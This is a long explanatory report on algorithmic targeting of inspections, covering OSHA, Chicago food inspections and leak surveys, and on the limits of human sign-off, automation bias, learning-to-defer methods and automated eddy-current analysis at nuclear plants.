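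Each year's list had two parts, the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates and the 7,000 or so that came next. Most local offices could not inspect every workplace assigned to them, so they entered the number they could inspect and software drew that many at random. Because the draw was random, the workplaces selected were comparable to those that were not, and Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this to measure the effect of inspections. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent.

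They then simulated other ways of choosing the same number of workplaces. One was to rank them by how many injuries a model expected. The other was to rank them by how many injuries an inspection would prevent:

expected injuries averted = expected injuries without an inspection − expected injuries with one

The two rankings can differ. Suppose a sawmill would have 40 injuries without an inspection and 39 with one, while a warehouse would have 20 without and 15 with. Ranking by expected injuries puts the sawmill first, while ranking by injuries prevented puts the warehouse first. The second ranking would be very hard to estimate without the lottery, because inspected workplaces would differ from the others in ways that also affect injuries.

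Ranking by averted injuries could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's programme did, and ranking by expected injuries could have done nearly as well. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) estimates the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade studied, worth nearly $1 billion. The gain does not seem to depend on hindsight. In an online appendix, Johnson and colleagues trained models on the lists from 2001 to 2006, applied them to those from 2007 to 2010, and found similar benefits.

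However, the study compares the models with an older rule and a lottery, not with inspectors' judgement. It shows how much an agency can lose by ranking on the wrong quantity, but it can't show that OSHA's inspectors would have chosen worse than the models, because they could not choose sites under the programme.

### Chicago's food inspections

Chicago's health department inspects more than 16,000 food establishments. In 2015 the city and outside data scientists built a model to prioritize routine inspections. The model was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. The facts included past violations, the time since the last inspection, the day's temperature, nearby burglaries and the inspector's group.

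To test the model, the city reordered inspections from September and October 2014 so that those with the highest scores came first. Each inspection kept its inspector and result, and the number of inspections per day didn't change. On the new schedule, inspectors would have found critical violations seven days earlier on average. Boston got its algorithms from a public tournament, and *Crowdsourcing City Government* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2016) reports that the algorithms were reasonably accurate on later inspections.

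The seven-day figure came from a simulation. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) found that the model's ranking reflected differences between inspectors as much as differences between restaurants. The city had sorted its inspectors into six groups by how often they cited critical violations. The strictest group cited them in 41 percent of inspections and the most lenient in 2.5 percent. These rates hardly changed at restaurants that more than one group had visited, so the gap came mainly from the inspectors.

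In the formula, with everything else equal, a visit from the strictest group of inspectors instead of the most lenient multiplied a restaurant's odds of a critical violation by about 17. A critical violation at its last inspection multiplied them by only 1.35. A clean restaurant due for a strict inspector could therefore easily rank above a dirty one due for a lenient inspector.

The groups worked in different parts of the city, with strict inspectors mostly in the north and centre, so the simulated schedule treated regions differently. Singh and colleagues repeated the simulation over 16 periods and found that critical violations in two of the city's nine regions were detected at least ten days later than the average. The actual schedule had treated the regions almost equally.

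Retraining the model without the inspector's group reduced the inequality but did not remove it, because other data, such as location, can still partly indicate who the inspector is. Three more elaborate ways of retraining had the same limitation. Changing how the city used the existing scores worked better, especially when Singh and colleagues reordered inspections only within each group, which made the differences between the strictest and most lenient groups negligible. Suppose a strict inspector has two restaurants with scores of 50 and 30, and a lenient inspector has two with scores of 6 and 3. The original method schedules both of the strict inspector's restaurants first, while the new one has each inspector start with the riskier of her own two.

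The new schedule found violations more slowly than the original, but some of the original's advantage may not have been achievable in practice. If the strictest inspectors did all their visits first, the others would have to wait, and then the strict ones would have nothing to do. Reordering visits within groups leaves everyone's daily workload unchanged.

### Records of where inspectors looked

Chicago's trouble is one version of a wider objection. A model trained on past inspections learns where inspectors looked and how strict they were, as well as where the defects are. Suppose two districts have equally dirty kitchens, but inspectors visit one twice as often. They will record about twice as many violations there. A model that counts violations will then send even more inspectors to that district, and their reports will seem to confirm its ranking. Counting violations per inspection removes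 this error but doesn't help with restaurants that nobody has inspected. A more powerful model trained on the same citations would not solve the problem either, and might just learn the inspectors' habits more accurately.

Supporters of the ranking can reply that inspectors learned from the same visits as the model. An inspector with ten years in one district has no experience of the kitchens she never entered, and her habits are harder to examine than the model's weights. Singh and colleagues could find the fault in Chicago's model because the city had published its data and code. An agency can also inspect some points at random to get less biased records.

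Another reply is to train the model on data that does not come from inspectors. Johnson and colleagues used injuries that employers had reported in a survey, so a lenient inspector could not make a dangerous factory look safe, though an employer still could by under-reporting. An article from the Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends OSHA to many firms that comply fully and misses others that under-report injuries or whose hazards have not yet hurt anyone badly. Being inspected might also lead a firm to report fewer injuries. Johnson and colleagues therefore focused on injuries serious enough to keep people off work, which employers tend to report more accurately.

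The article's author was building a larger database to look for other warning signs, such as financial trouble and violations of other agencies' rules. The article does not recommend giving inspectors more discretion. If the model is missing something that can be recorded for every workplace, adding it to the data will usually help more than relying on each inspector to remember it.

### What one score leaves out

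Chicago's model predicted whether an inspection would find a critical violation, so it gave all critical violations equal weight. It also used citations to measure danger, although some inspectors prefer to help an owner fix a problem on the spot rather than cite it. A kitchen with serious problems may therefore have a clean record if such an inspector visits it.

When a model leaves out an aim, an agency can change what the model predicts, as Johnson and colleagues did when they ranked workplaces by averted injuries. It can address fairness in a similar way, with a rule that applies to the whole list. Reordering within groups made Chicago's simulated schedule fairer without anyone having to override an individual restaurant's score. An inspector who moved a few restaurants up the list to help a neglected district could not have known how far behind that district was, or which other district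 would wait longer as a result.

But a rule protects only the groups that somebody thought to check. Singh and colleagues found large differences between regions and only small ones by race and income, though they warn that their method may measure differences by race and income poorly. If the city had tested its schedule only for racial differences, it might have concluded that the schedule was fair and left two regions waiting.

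## The case that human sign-off is not a safeguard by itself

An inspector who has the authority to reject a model's flags may still approve nearly all of them, or reject the wrong ones. Her sign-off then makes the process look checked without making it more accurate. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that lawmakers have mostly ignored this possibility. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, 8 were official guidance, and 10 were about American tools that score criminal defendants or reports of child neglect.

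Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that a person must keep discretion over the outcome. For example, the developer of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to be arrested again, tells agencies to encourage staff to override the program's scores where appropriate. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

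### Two minutes per flag

A factory inspector who had to confirm or dismiss 240 flags in an eight-hour shift would have two minutes for each. Her presence alone might satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions. Green thinks such bans protect few people, because most high-stakes government systems already leave the last step to a person and the wording of these laws lets a nominal reviewer count as human involvement.

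Giving the inspector real discretion doesn't ensure she will use it well. In the research Green reviews, people follow bad advice and reject good advice. Researchers reported in 2020 that London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override a risk tool's advice, but mainly to detain defendants it recommended releasing.

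The requirements for "meaningful" involvement may not help much either. Our inspector is already free to disagree with the model. Explaining each flag to her could make her worse at spotting errors, since several studies found that explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Other studies found that automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. She also can't weigh all the relevant information about a part in two minutes.

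Most of this evidence comes from courts, police forces and laboratory volunteers, and all of it dates from 2022 or earlier. It is good reason for a factory to test its reviewers, but the factory can't work out from it how many errors those reviewers miss.

### How oversight can make a bad system acceptable

Green also argues that oversight rules do harm by making it easier to adopt systems that nobody should trust. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court doubted the accuracy of COMPAS risk scores but allowed judges to consult them in sentencing as long as they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because judges have no reason to look at a score that must not change any sentence, and the court's doubts about its accuracy still matter if it may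 change some.

Agencies can promote an algorithm and still cite human review to deflect criticism of it. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When critics pointed to its limitations, the service called it merely a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

If something goes wrong, the reviewer may also take the blame. In a case that came to light in 2020, Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put into use a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96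 percent of the time.

### The moral crumple zone at Three Mile Island

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this kind of misplaced blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, and the system keeps its good reputation.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, and a relief valve opened to release pressure. The valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained out. Backup water couldn't get through because workers had left other valves closed after a routine test two days earlier,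 and nothing in the control room showed this.

The operators could not read the reactor's water level directly and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Amid dozens of alarms and error messages, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

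Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but she objects that this account left out the designers who had provided no gauge and the managers who had ignored recurring filter clogs and cut corners on valve tests to save money.

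Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses. By the time the public learned of this, nearly two years after the first overdose, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects operators to become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system's failure, mainly after highly publicised accidents, before anyone has had time to investigate.

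Suppose our factory inspector dismisses a flag and the part later breaks and injures someone. The record will show her name, the time and the dismissed flag, but probably not who decided she should review 240 flags a day. Even if she made a mistake, disciplining her won't give the next inspector any more time.

### Losing the practice needed to step in

The Three Mile Island operators had to take over from an automatic system when it was already failing. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people often take over badly. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, including rare emergencies. But physical skills fade without use, and people remember how a process behaves by working with it and seeing the results. After years of watching a machine, an experienced operator may be no better than a beginner, and an emergency demands more skill than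 routine operation.

Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her time depended on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, and that their successors would lack those skills. Sandia could face the same problem. Operators who spent years finding cracks at a microscope can use that experience with the new software, but those who start with the software get a week's training. Sandia may need to keep giving its newer operators parts to inspect without highlights, much as Bainbridge suggested that plant operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift.

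She also points out that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. This is less of a problem for our factory inspector, who makes a decision every two minutes, than for a Sandia operator watching for cracks that the software hasn't highlighted. If such a crack turns up in one part in a thousand, the operator may look at hundreds of images in a row without finding one.

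Bainbridge wrote about processes that an operator may have only seconds or minutes to save. She notes that people solve problems well when they have time and less well under pressure. Inspecting a ceramic part can usually wait a day, so an inspection manager can often remove the time pressure by assigning fewer flags.

### What a site visit adds

Bainbridge raises another problem that more time doesn't solve. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to check it. If the two disagree, the company has no obvious reason to believe the person, so Bainbridge calls the checking an "impossible task". It becomes possible if the person can get information that the system doesn't have, as inspection teams often can.

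In the earlier example, each flag had about a 15 percent chance of being right. Suppose the flags are possible leaks, and a crew visits each one with a listening device. The crew hears a suspicious noise at 90 percent of the real leaks and at 5 percent of the points without one. Hearing the noise multiplies the odds of a leak by 90/5, or 18, which raises the chance from 15 to 77 percent. If the crew hears nothing, the chance falls to about 2 percent. A clerk who sees only the model's score adds no new evidence, so the chance is still 15 percent after she approves the flag.

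Many reviewers fall between the crew and the clerk. The Dallas employees who check flagged photographs may notice things the software overlooked, but only the code officers, who must visit before any citation, can see behind the hedge. The Detroit arrest shows why such a requirement matters, because the police treated the match as enough when they could have looked for more evidence first. Matches that are wrong 96 percent of the time might still be useful leads if detectives had to confirm them independently, although Green thinks cities should ban police facial recognition altogether.

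This reply to Green is strong for finding decisions, provided the team visits the site or runs its own test. It fails for most selection decisions because the person who approves a list of streets has not yet visited any of them. Unless she knows something relevant that is missing from the model's data, she is in the same position as the clerk.

### Is a weak check better than none?

Defenders of sign-off can also reply that even a tired reviewer catches some mistakes. Suppose a factory would otherwise scrap all 585 flagged parts, of which 495 are sound and 90 are defective. A reviewer saves only a third of the sound parts (165) and wrongly passes a fifth of the defective ones (18). Her review is still worthwhile if passing a defective part is less than about nine times as bad as scrapping a sound one. That may be true for bathroom tiles, but it is very unlikely to be true for nuclear weapons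 parts.

The reply is weaker when applied to choosing where to inspect. A reviewer who approves the list unchanged does not improve it, and careless swaps can make it worse, as the restaurant example showed.

Green warns that an agency may adopt a poor system because having a reviewer reassures everyone. He doesn't want to remove reviewers, though. A weak check may be better than no check on the same system, but worse than repairing the system or not buying it.

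Some reviewers do correct errors, even when choosing which cases to investigate. Green cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which neglect reports to investigate. The staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. Each organisation still needs evidence about its own reviewers, because one office's success doesn't prove that another's reviewers will do as well.

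### Testing the reviewers first

Green would require agencies to produce that evidence before they adopt a high-stakes system, an approach he calls institutional oversight. The agency would first have to justify in writing using the algorithm at all. It would have to consider whether the use is so harmful that no safeguard could make it acceptable, how much the decision depends on individual circumstances, and how reliable the algorithm is given what is at stake.

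A reliable algorithm can make most of the decisions that need little discretion. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should make it without the algorithm. In mixed cases, people should also decide without the algorithm until tests show that it improves their decisions. By this standard, a well-tested model could choose most of the places to listen for leaks, but a person would still decide whether to cite a homeowner whose tall grass is a permitted wildflower meadow.

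If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the system is in use. A factory could mix parts with known cracks into a normal day's work and count how many of the algorithm's mistakes its inspectors correct. The inspectors would get their usual two minutes per flag, since a test that gave them half an hour per part would reveal little about how they do their job.

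Finally, the agency must publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Green intends the full process only for high-stakes uses, and it would be excessive for a survey of leaking pipes.

### What regulators now say

Regulators have accepted much of Green's criticism, though they have not adopted his full process. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed British law to treat a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, covers how organisations can tell whether the rules on such decisions apply to them (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). In May, the ICO (2026) acknowledged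 evidence that organisations were applying meaningful human involvement inconsistently. It had already looked at more than 30 employers' use of automated recruitment tools. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, the ICO found that employers often relied solely on the tools without effective oversight.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, comes closer to Green's position. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it warns that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes and should not let an organisation escape accountability. If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it were deciding alone.

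EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) contains measures that would help our factory inspector, including a maximum workload per shift, regular tests of her judgement without the system, and a search for root causes after a failure instead of "scapegoating". The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance. It includes tracking how many errors their reviewers detect, but sets no minimum.

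The EDPS also advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly. This is sensible for a system that acts unless somebody stops it. But even a good inspection model raises many false flags when defects are rare, so the advice could rule out a good model if every false flag counted as an intervention.

The checklist recommends planting simulated anomalies in reviewers' work to keep them alert. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. Managers could reduce this risk by telling reviewers afterwards which anomalies were planted, so that reviewers don't blame the model for them.

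The checklist also recommends auditing a sample of past decisions, such as 10 percent, that includes both positive and negative outcomes. For a leak survey, that would include streets the model did not flag. But an auditor who only rereads the satellite data for those streets may miss the same leaks the model missed, so somebody has to go there and listen for them.

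## The case for dividing authority by rule, and how final points are selected

Inspectors know things that a model's data leave out, but a good model may still rank most points better than they do, and a reviewer's sign-off may improve nothing. Supporters of dividing the decision therefore want the organisation to write a rule in advance under which some inspection points are chosen by the model's ranking, some by the inspectors and some at random.

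The main advantage of a rule is that it is set in advance. Without one, an inspector who wants to drop a flagged restaurant has to decide how far to trust her hunch when she finds it most convincing. A manager who decides in January how many such changes to allow can look at how last year's hunches turned out.

### When a visit pays for itself

Suppose a check costs $500, and finding a defect now avoids a loss of $5,000 later. If a point has a 20 percent chance of a defect, a visit avoids $1,000 on average and is worth making. At 5 percent it avoids only $250 and isn't. The break-even chance is 500/5,000, or 10 percent. If *p* is the probability of a defect, *c* the cost of inspecting and *L* the loss avoided by finding the defect, the rule is

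inspect when *p* > *c* / *L*

*L* is usually smaller than the damage a defect could do, because the organisation still has to pay for the repair and somebody might have noticed the problem anyway. The formula also assumes that inspectors always find the defect when they visit. If they find only 80 percent of defects, the threshold rises to 12.5 percent. Researchers who helped Flint, Michigan, look for lead pipes built such costs into a formula.

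A threshold is useful only if the model's probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 20 of every 100 points with a score of 20 percent turn out to be defective. Many models rank points sensibly but give inaccurate probabilities. A crew can still use such a model to pick the 50 riskiest points, but can't tell whether the fiftieth is worth spending $500 to inspect. The organisation can check the probabilities by grouping past inspections by score and counting the defects in each group.

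### Ranking when crews are scarce

Often more points pass the threshold than the crews can visit, so the organisation must rank them. Ranking by probability alone can waste much of a crew's day. Suppose a crew has six hours, and each visit costs $500 in permits and equipment hire on top of wages that the utility pays anyway. The expected gain from a visit is *pL* − *c*, where *p* is the probability of a fault, *L* is the loss avoided by finding it, and *c* is the $500 cost of the visit.

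| Point | Chance of a defect | Loss avoided | Hours, with travel | Expected gain | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main under a side street | 40% | $5,000 | 2 | $1,500 | $750 |
| Main under a distant factory | 15% | $30,000 | 5 | $4,000 | $800 |
| Valve beside the depot | 25% | $5,000 | 0.5 | $750 | $1,500 |

A crew that chooses points by probability visits the side street and then the valve, gains $2,250, and has too little time left for the factory. A crew that chooses by gain per hour visits the valve and then the factory, and gains $4,750.

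Even gain per hour is an approximation, because travel time depends on where the crew has just been. Two mediocre points on one street may be a better use of a morning than one good point across town. Software can plan the route, but the crew leader should be free to change it, for example if they know a bridge is closed.

A shortage of crews also raises the threshold in practice. Suppose a utility with the original costs of $500 and $5,000 can make 300 visits a year, and the point ranked 300th has a 22 percent chance of a defect. The next point has almost the same chance, so visiting it would gain about $600, but the utility has no visits left. Managers need to know about that lost $600 when they set the budget. Otherwise they may assume that the remaining points were skipped because their predicted risk was low, rather than because no crews were available.

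### Mandatory points, reserved slots and exceptions

A full selection rule has other parts besides the ranking. An organisation with 200 visits a month might divide them like this:

| Part of the list | Visits | How the points are chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory points | 30 | Law or policy names them |
| Ranking | 120 | Highest expected gain per hour |
| Reserved slots | 30 | Inspectors choose |
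| Random share | 20 | A lottery picks among unflagged points |

Crews inspect mandatory points whatever their score. For example, American railroads must still carry out a weekly visual inspection under their waiver. Mandatory visits make most sense where a failure would be catastrophic but is so rare that the model has hardly any examples to learn from. They are also a way to keep promises, such as a promise to revisit every restaurant that had to close last year. The danger is that managers may add a category after each accident and never remove one. If the 30 mandatory visits grew to 150, only 50 visits would be left for the other three parts.

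Reserved slots give inspectors a set number of visits to use as they like. An inspector can act on what she hears about a head cook without having to prove it to anyone, and bad hunches can waste only the reserved visits. Senegal's tax administration reserved a much larger share than 30 in 200 in one programme, where inspectors chose half the audits and an algorithm chose the other half.

The organisation can also compare the two hit rates, but the comparison is unfair if the ranking fills its slots first. The ranking then takes the obvious cases that the inspectors would have picked too, and the inspectors have to choose from what remains. Their lower hit rate would be weak evidence about their judgement. It would be fairer to have the inspectors write their list before they see the model's, and to credit any restaurant on both lists to both sides.

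Sometimes an inspector will want to depart from the ranking. Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, recommends "documented exceptions" in GovTech's *Analytics with a Side of Discretion*, borrowing the phrase from the law professor William Simon. An official may depart from a rule that doesn't fit the case, but must openly record what she did instead. Goldsmith was writing about the checklists that restaurant inspectors follow during an inspection, and he thought tablets and analytics would make it easier to detect abuse of this freedom. The same idea works for a list of flags. The inspector would record which restaurant she dropped or added, the model's score and her reason.

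If ten inspectors drop flagged restaurants because the restaurants have closed for good, the organisation should add closures to the model's data so that inspectors no longer have to explain these removals. But asking for a reason only when an inspector departs from the list makes it easier to follow the list without thinking, which may encourage automation bias. A short form would help, as would asking for reasons on a sample of the flags that inspectors accept.

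Some of the dropped restaurants belong in the lottery too, so that somebody checks whether the exceptions were right.

### What the random share buys

In the example, crews inspect 20 unflagged points a month, chosen by lottery. Suppose they find four defects in the 200 points inspected over ten months. The estimated miss rate among unflagged points is then 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.8 to 5 percent. If the organisation has 10,000 unflagged points, it is probably missing about 200 defects, with a plausible range of 80 to 500.

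This 2 percent is a share of unflagged points, and the share of defects that the model misses can be far larger. If crews found 100 defects at flagged points over the same period, the model would be missing about two defects for every one it caught. Data from flagged points alone could not have revealed this.

Random visits are an expensive way to get this information. Each one costs $500 and has a 2 percent chance of avoiding a $5,000 loss, which makes it worth $100 on average, so the 200 visits lose $80,000 in total. Managers under pressure to raise the hit rate will be tempted to cut them first.

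Small lotteries also provide weak evidence that a model is good. The invented organisation in the report's first worked example had only ten defects among 9,415 unflagged points. A lottery of 200 points would find none of them about four times in five. But finding no defects in 200 visits is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.5 percent, which would mean roughly 140 missed defects. The organisation could pool several years of draws, provided the model and the pipes haven't changed much. It could also draw more heavily where misses are more likely, such as by visiting one in ten of the points just below the threshold and one in 100 of the rest. Each defect found would then count as ten in the first group and 100 in the second.

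### The feedback loop without it

A model that learns only from the points it chose can stay wrong indefinitely. Suppose 10 percent of the restaurants in each half of a city have serious violations. By bad luck, early inspections suggest 12 percent in the north and 6 percent in the south, so the model sends every crew north. As results come in, the northern estimate falls to 10 percent, but the southern estimate stays at 6 percent because no one inspects there, so the model keeps sending every crew north.

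Inspections thus correct the model's overestimates, but its underestimates remain because they don't lead to inspections. Conditions in the south could also get worse without the model's data changing. If the city made ten random visits a month in the south, it would have 100 results after ten months and would expect about ten violations, enough to cast doubt on the 6 percent figure.

The loop also makes the model look more accurate in tests than it is, because an evaluator who checks it only against past inspections is testing it on the northern restaurants, where its estimate is now accurate.

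### How a deferral rule works

The rules so far divide up visits, whereas a deferral rule usually divides decisions about findings, sending some cases to a person and letting the model settle the rest. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a system. It combines a classifier that can settle cases with a rejector that assigns each case to the classifier or the expert.

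Suppose the question is whether a part has a crack, and the classifier gives a particular image an 85 percent chance of showing a sound part. If it answers "sound", it will be right 85 percent of the time on images like this. An inspector who would be right 90 percent of the time should have the case. To make as few errors as possible, the system should

defer when P(inspector is right | case) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | case)

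Mozannar and Sontag also allow for the cost of the inspector's time. If a wrong answer costs $1,000 and a review costs $80, a review is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of error by more than 0.08. The inspector's advantage over the model is only 0.05, so the model should decide the case.

Neither probability is known at the start. To learn them, the system needs training examples with three parts, which are the image, the correct answer and the inspector's answer. It gives each image a score for "sound", a score for "cracked" and an extra one for "defer", then converts the three into shares that add up to 100 percent. Training reduces this quantity over all the examples:

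loss = −log(share of the correct answer) − *k* × log(share of "defer")

*k* is 1 if the inspector was right and 0 if she was wrong. Every example raises the share of the correct answer, and the examples she got right also raise the share of "defer". For the image above, the three probabilities are 85 percent for sound, 15 percent for cracked and 90 percent for the inspector being right. They add up to 190 percent, so ideal training scales them down to shares of about 45, 8 and 47 percent. "Defer" has the largest share, so the case goes to the inspector. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising this loss leads to the best choice between inspector and model, if the model is flexible enough and has enough data.

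An easier method would be to train the classifier alone and then compare its confidence with the inspector's record. Mozannar and Sontag explain with an example why this can fail. If the inspector is perfect on the most common kind of part, a simple classifier that tries to learn every kind may be poor at all of them. A classifier trained with her answers can concentrate on the parts she finds difficult. In a factory, however, this classifier might be useless on common parts if she left.

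The shares are more reliable for choosing who answers than for estimating probabilities. Dividing the 47 percent for "defer" by the remaining 53 percent recovers the inspector's 90 percent chance of being right. But if training produced a "defer" share of 60 percent, the same calculation would give her a 150 percent chance. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma, 2022) points out that the method can yield invalid probabilities and proposes another loss that avoids the problem. The problem matters to a manager who wants to use the inspector's estimated accuracy to set staffing as well as to route cases.

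### Knowing how often the reviewer is wrong

The rule can send cases to the wrong place if its estimate of the inspector's accuracy is wrong. A good estimate is hard to get because it requires knowing the correct answer for a large sample of cases she has judged. A factory can get those answers by cutting parts open or planting cracked ones, but a tax office that closes a file usually never learns whether the taxpayer was honest.

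One overall accuracy figure isn't enough either, because the two kinds of error are not equally serious. If passing a cracked part is nine times as bad as scrapping a sound one, the classifier should reject the part in the example, because a 15 percent chance of the worse error outweighs an 85 percent chance of the lesser one. Whether to ask the inspector then depends separately on how often she misses cracks and how often she rejects sound parts.

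The inspector's error rates also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites an experiment with 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy scans that they correctly cleared fell from 82.74 percent in the early morning to 71.70 percent in the late morning. If the inspector's accuracy fell by the same 11 points, from 90 to 79 percent, the system should stop sending her the image and let the classifier, which is 85 percent accurate, answer instead.

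Mou and colleagues built a system that can make this switch. It tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and updates its estimate of her reliability as the day goes on. It beat the standard method at recognising everyday objects, reading chest X-rays and detecting hate speech. All the experts were simulated, though in the object-recognition task their accuracy followed the records of real people. The system also needs feedback fairly soon on whether the expert was right. Mou and colleagues tested it with delayed, mistaken and missing feedback, but an inspector who passes a cracked part may not hear about it for years. A factory could also give a tired inspector a break, an option that a deferral rule alone does not include.

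Workload is another difficulty. The factory inspector in the previous section could give 240 flags two minutes each. If the rule sent her 300, either 60 would wait or she would have to rush, and her error rate would no longer match the one the system had learned. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (2026) treats the burden of asking a person as changing with the state of the queue, so a case worth her attention at nine in the morning may not be worth it when 40 others are waiting. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most deferral methods learn their rule beforehand from recorded decisions. The paper's own system instead learns each person's strengths as cases arrive, within limits on how much work each can take.

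A random share of the cases that the model settles alone also needs to be rechecked, because no inspector sees them. A factory that rechecks only the parts its inspector reviewed would learn how well she inspects, but it would miss any cracks in the parts she never saw.

### Two analyses and a referee

The nuclear industry has long had a way to divide decisions about findings without predicting who will be right. In a pressurised-water reactor, hot water from the core flows through the tubes of a steam generator and boils separate water outside them. The tube walls are the thinnest part of the barrier around the reactor's water. During shutdowns, a probe travels through the tubes and induces small electric currents, called eddy currents, in the metal. Cracks and worn patches disturb the currents, and analysts look for these disturbances in the recorded signals.

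A primary and a secondary analyst examine the data independently, and a resolution analyst settles their disagreements. The NRC describes an exercise that imitated field practice on a mock-up with hundreds of flaws, in which eleven teams with these three roles took part.

If each analyst misses 20 percent of flaws, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4 percent. But some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Suppose neither analyst can see 10 percent of flaws, and each misses one in nine of the others. Each still misses 20 percent overall, but now both miss about 11 percent. The resolution analyst can't recover these flaws, because neither analyst reported them and there is no disagreement to resolve. The value of the second analysis depends on how few mistakes it makes and how much they differ from those of the first.

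People may also agree that a flaw exists but differ on how serious it is. Inspection teams that examined a steam generator retired from the Surry plant in Virginia reported significantly different sizes for the same flaws, according to an older report published by the NRC.

### Where software may replace an analyst

Plants have used software to analyse these signals since the early 1980s. It can replace the primary analyst, the secondary analyst or both, according to the NRC's *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data*. The paper describes guidelines from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American power industry's research body, that require the software to pass two tests. In the first, a general test, the software must be shown, with 90 percent confidence, to detect at least 80 percent of the flaws in every category. By the usual statistics,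 11 detections out of 11 would be enough, or 17 out of 18. False alarms don't count against it at this stage. The second test uses signals from the particular plant and includes kinds of damage that the plant might develop later.

The guidelines are stricter if software replaces both analysts. The two programs must use different kinds of algorithm, and buying them from different companies is not enough if they detect flaws in a similar way. The guidelines also recommend that at least one human team review how the programs characterised the signals.

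Argonne National Laboratory, which did the study for the NRC, tested a widely used program on the mock-up. The program detected flaws at least as well as human analysts along most of the tube, but only with more false alarms. Argonne also gave two reasons the program could miss a flaw that a person would see. It ignored signals below a set strength, whereas human analysts have no such minimum, and its rules covered known kinds of damage, so a new kind might not match any. Argonne therefore thought human analysis particularly important where programs replace both analysts.

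This Argonne work, finished in 2012, concerned programs with hand-written rules. Zetec, which sells automated analysis software, cited an EPRI survey in its *RevospECT PRO Brochure* (2016) in which more than 95 percent of plants used automated analysis for the second look. It expected more than 30 percent to use it for the first or only look within two inspection cycles. Framatome offers fully automatic analysis (*Steam Generator Automated ET Data Analysis System*, 2025), though this doesn't show how many plants rely on it. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (2025), Elen, Prowant and colleagues at two US national laboratories still describe automated analysis as a support for human inspectors. In the abstract, they judge that machine-learning systems are close to being able to pass performance tests, and they warn of a possible shortage of certified analysts.

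The case for giving software one of the two analyst positions is strongest when the software has passed tests on the kinds of damage the plant expects and a person still examines all the data independently. That person might notice a strange signal that matches none of the program's rules. The case for letting software fill both positions is much weaker in a plant whose tubes may be starting to fail in a new way.

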